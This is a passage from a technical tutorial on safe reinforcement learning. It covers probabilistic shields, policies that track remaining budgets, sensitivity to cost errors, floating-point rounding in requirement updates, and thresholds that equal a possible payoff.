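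Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, in a finite model, their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every choice of probabilities in the set. Their experiments show that shields based on single estimates can violate the limit. The division of risk lets the shield permit every safe policy without relying on guesses about what the system would have done in situations that didn't arise.

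*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related guarantee for systems that learn from recorded data. With a stated probability, every action its shield allows is safe in the true model, but it may block more actions than a shield based on the true probabilities would. Probability ranges protect against transitions missing from the data only if they allow those transitions a nonzero probability. Some risk of such a transition then always remains, so data alone can't support a guarantee on every run.

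### Policies that ignore the running total

A policy that doesn't take into account its remaining requirement or budget is either too cautious after a good start, like the mining robot that always senses immediately, or breaks the limit after a bad start.

Both faults show up in the final totals. The cautious policy leaves much of its budget unused in most runs, while the bold one exceeds the limit mainly in runs that used much of the budget early on. The designer can also test the controller directly by putting it in the same state with two different totals, one of which leaves too little budget for some action. If the controller takes that action in both cases, it isn't using the total.

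A plan that tracks its total cost can still exceed the budget if the individual costs are slightly wrong. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best achievable reward changes continuously with the rewards but can jump when a cost or the budget changes. In the earlier three-step example, the best plan uses the whole budget of 5. If the third option costs 2.01 instead of 2, that plan exceeds the budget, and the best plan within budget earns 6 instead of 10. A designer should therefore recalculate the plan with slightly higher costs to see whether it depends on fitting the budget exactly.

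### Rounding errors

The update for the remaining requirement, x′ = (x − r)/γ, divides any error in x by γ at every step. With γ = 0.95, an error grows about 169-fold in 100 steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so errors start out tiny, but after roughly 700 steps they can be as large as 20, the highest possible payoff when no reward exceeds 1.

Suppose such a planner can earn 1 at every step and the threshold is 20, so it must earn 1 every time. The true requirement stays at 20. If rounding makes it slightly larger, it exceeds the guaranteed value and the planner finds no allowed action, even though the run is exactly on course. An empty list of allowed actions after a correct start is therefore a sign of rounding errors or a wrong model. An error in the other direction produces no warning, because the planner still finds an action it can accept, though that action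 may leave it slightly short.

The effect on the payoff remains small in both cases because discounting cancels out the growth of the errors. If each update is off by at most δ, the total effect is at most γδ/(1 − γ), as with deliberate rounding. For γ = 0.95, this is 19δ. If no action is allowed, the planner can take the action with the highest guaranteed payoff and will miss the threshold by no more than this bound.

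To keep the guarantee exact, the designer can raise the threshold by γδ/(1 − γ) at the start and always round the remaining requirement down. Rounding down never removes an allowed action, and the higher threshold makes up for the total error. This method works only if the guaranteed value is at least the raised threshold. If it isn't, the planner can store the requirement as an exact fraction. For γ = 19/20 and whole-number rewards and thresholds, the denominator has at most about 128 digits after 100 steps, which a computer can easily handle.

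Keeping the budget in the units of the first step avoids the growing errors, but the policy then also needs the number of elapsed steps as an input. In Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues rescale the remaining budget so that its update rule is the same at every step.

Undiscounted totals don't magnify errors, but even a tiny error can matter when the total is at the limit. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 is slightly more than 0.3, so a program with a budget of 0.3 may reject the third cost of 0.1. Counting in whole units, such as cents instead of dollars, prevents this.

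### Thresholds that equal a possible payoff

If a policy has a positive probability of earning exactly the threshold, a small error can greatly change the measured risk. For the mining robot that tries the safe mode up to twice, the risk is 0 at a threshold of 6.25 but 16% at 6.26.

Simulated runs that stop while further rewards still seem possible can't show whether a payoff of exactly 6.25 meets the threshold. The calculation that follows all runs for a fixed number of steps has the same limitation. Simulating more runs doesn't help, because about 16% of the new runs are undecided too.

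A designer can check for this problem by measuring the risk at thresholds slightly below and above the intended one. A large difference suggests that some payoff with positive probability lies at or very near the threshold. For a finite controller, the designer can then use Bertrand and colleagues' stopping rule. Otherwise, the designer can lower the threshold slightly, for example from 6.25 to 6.24, if the requirement allows it.
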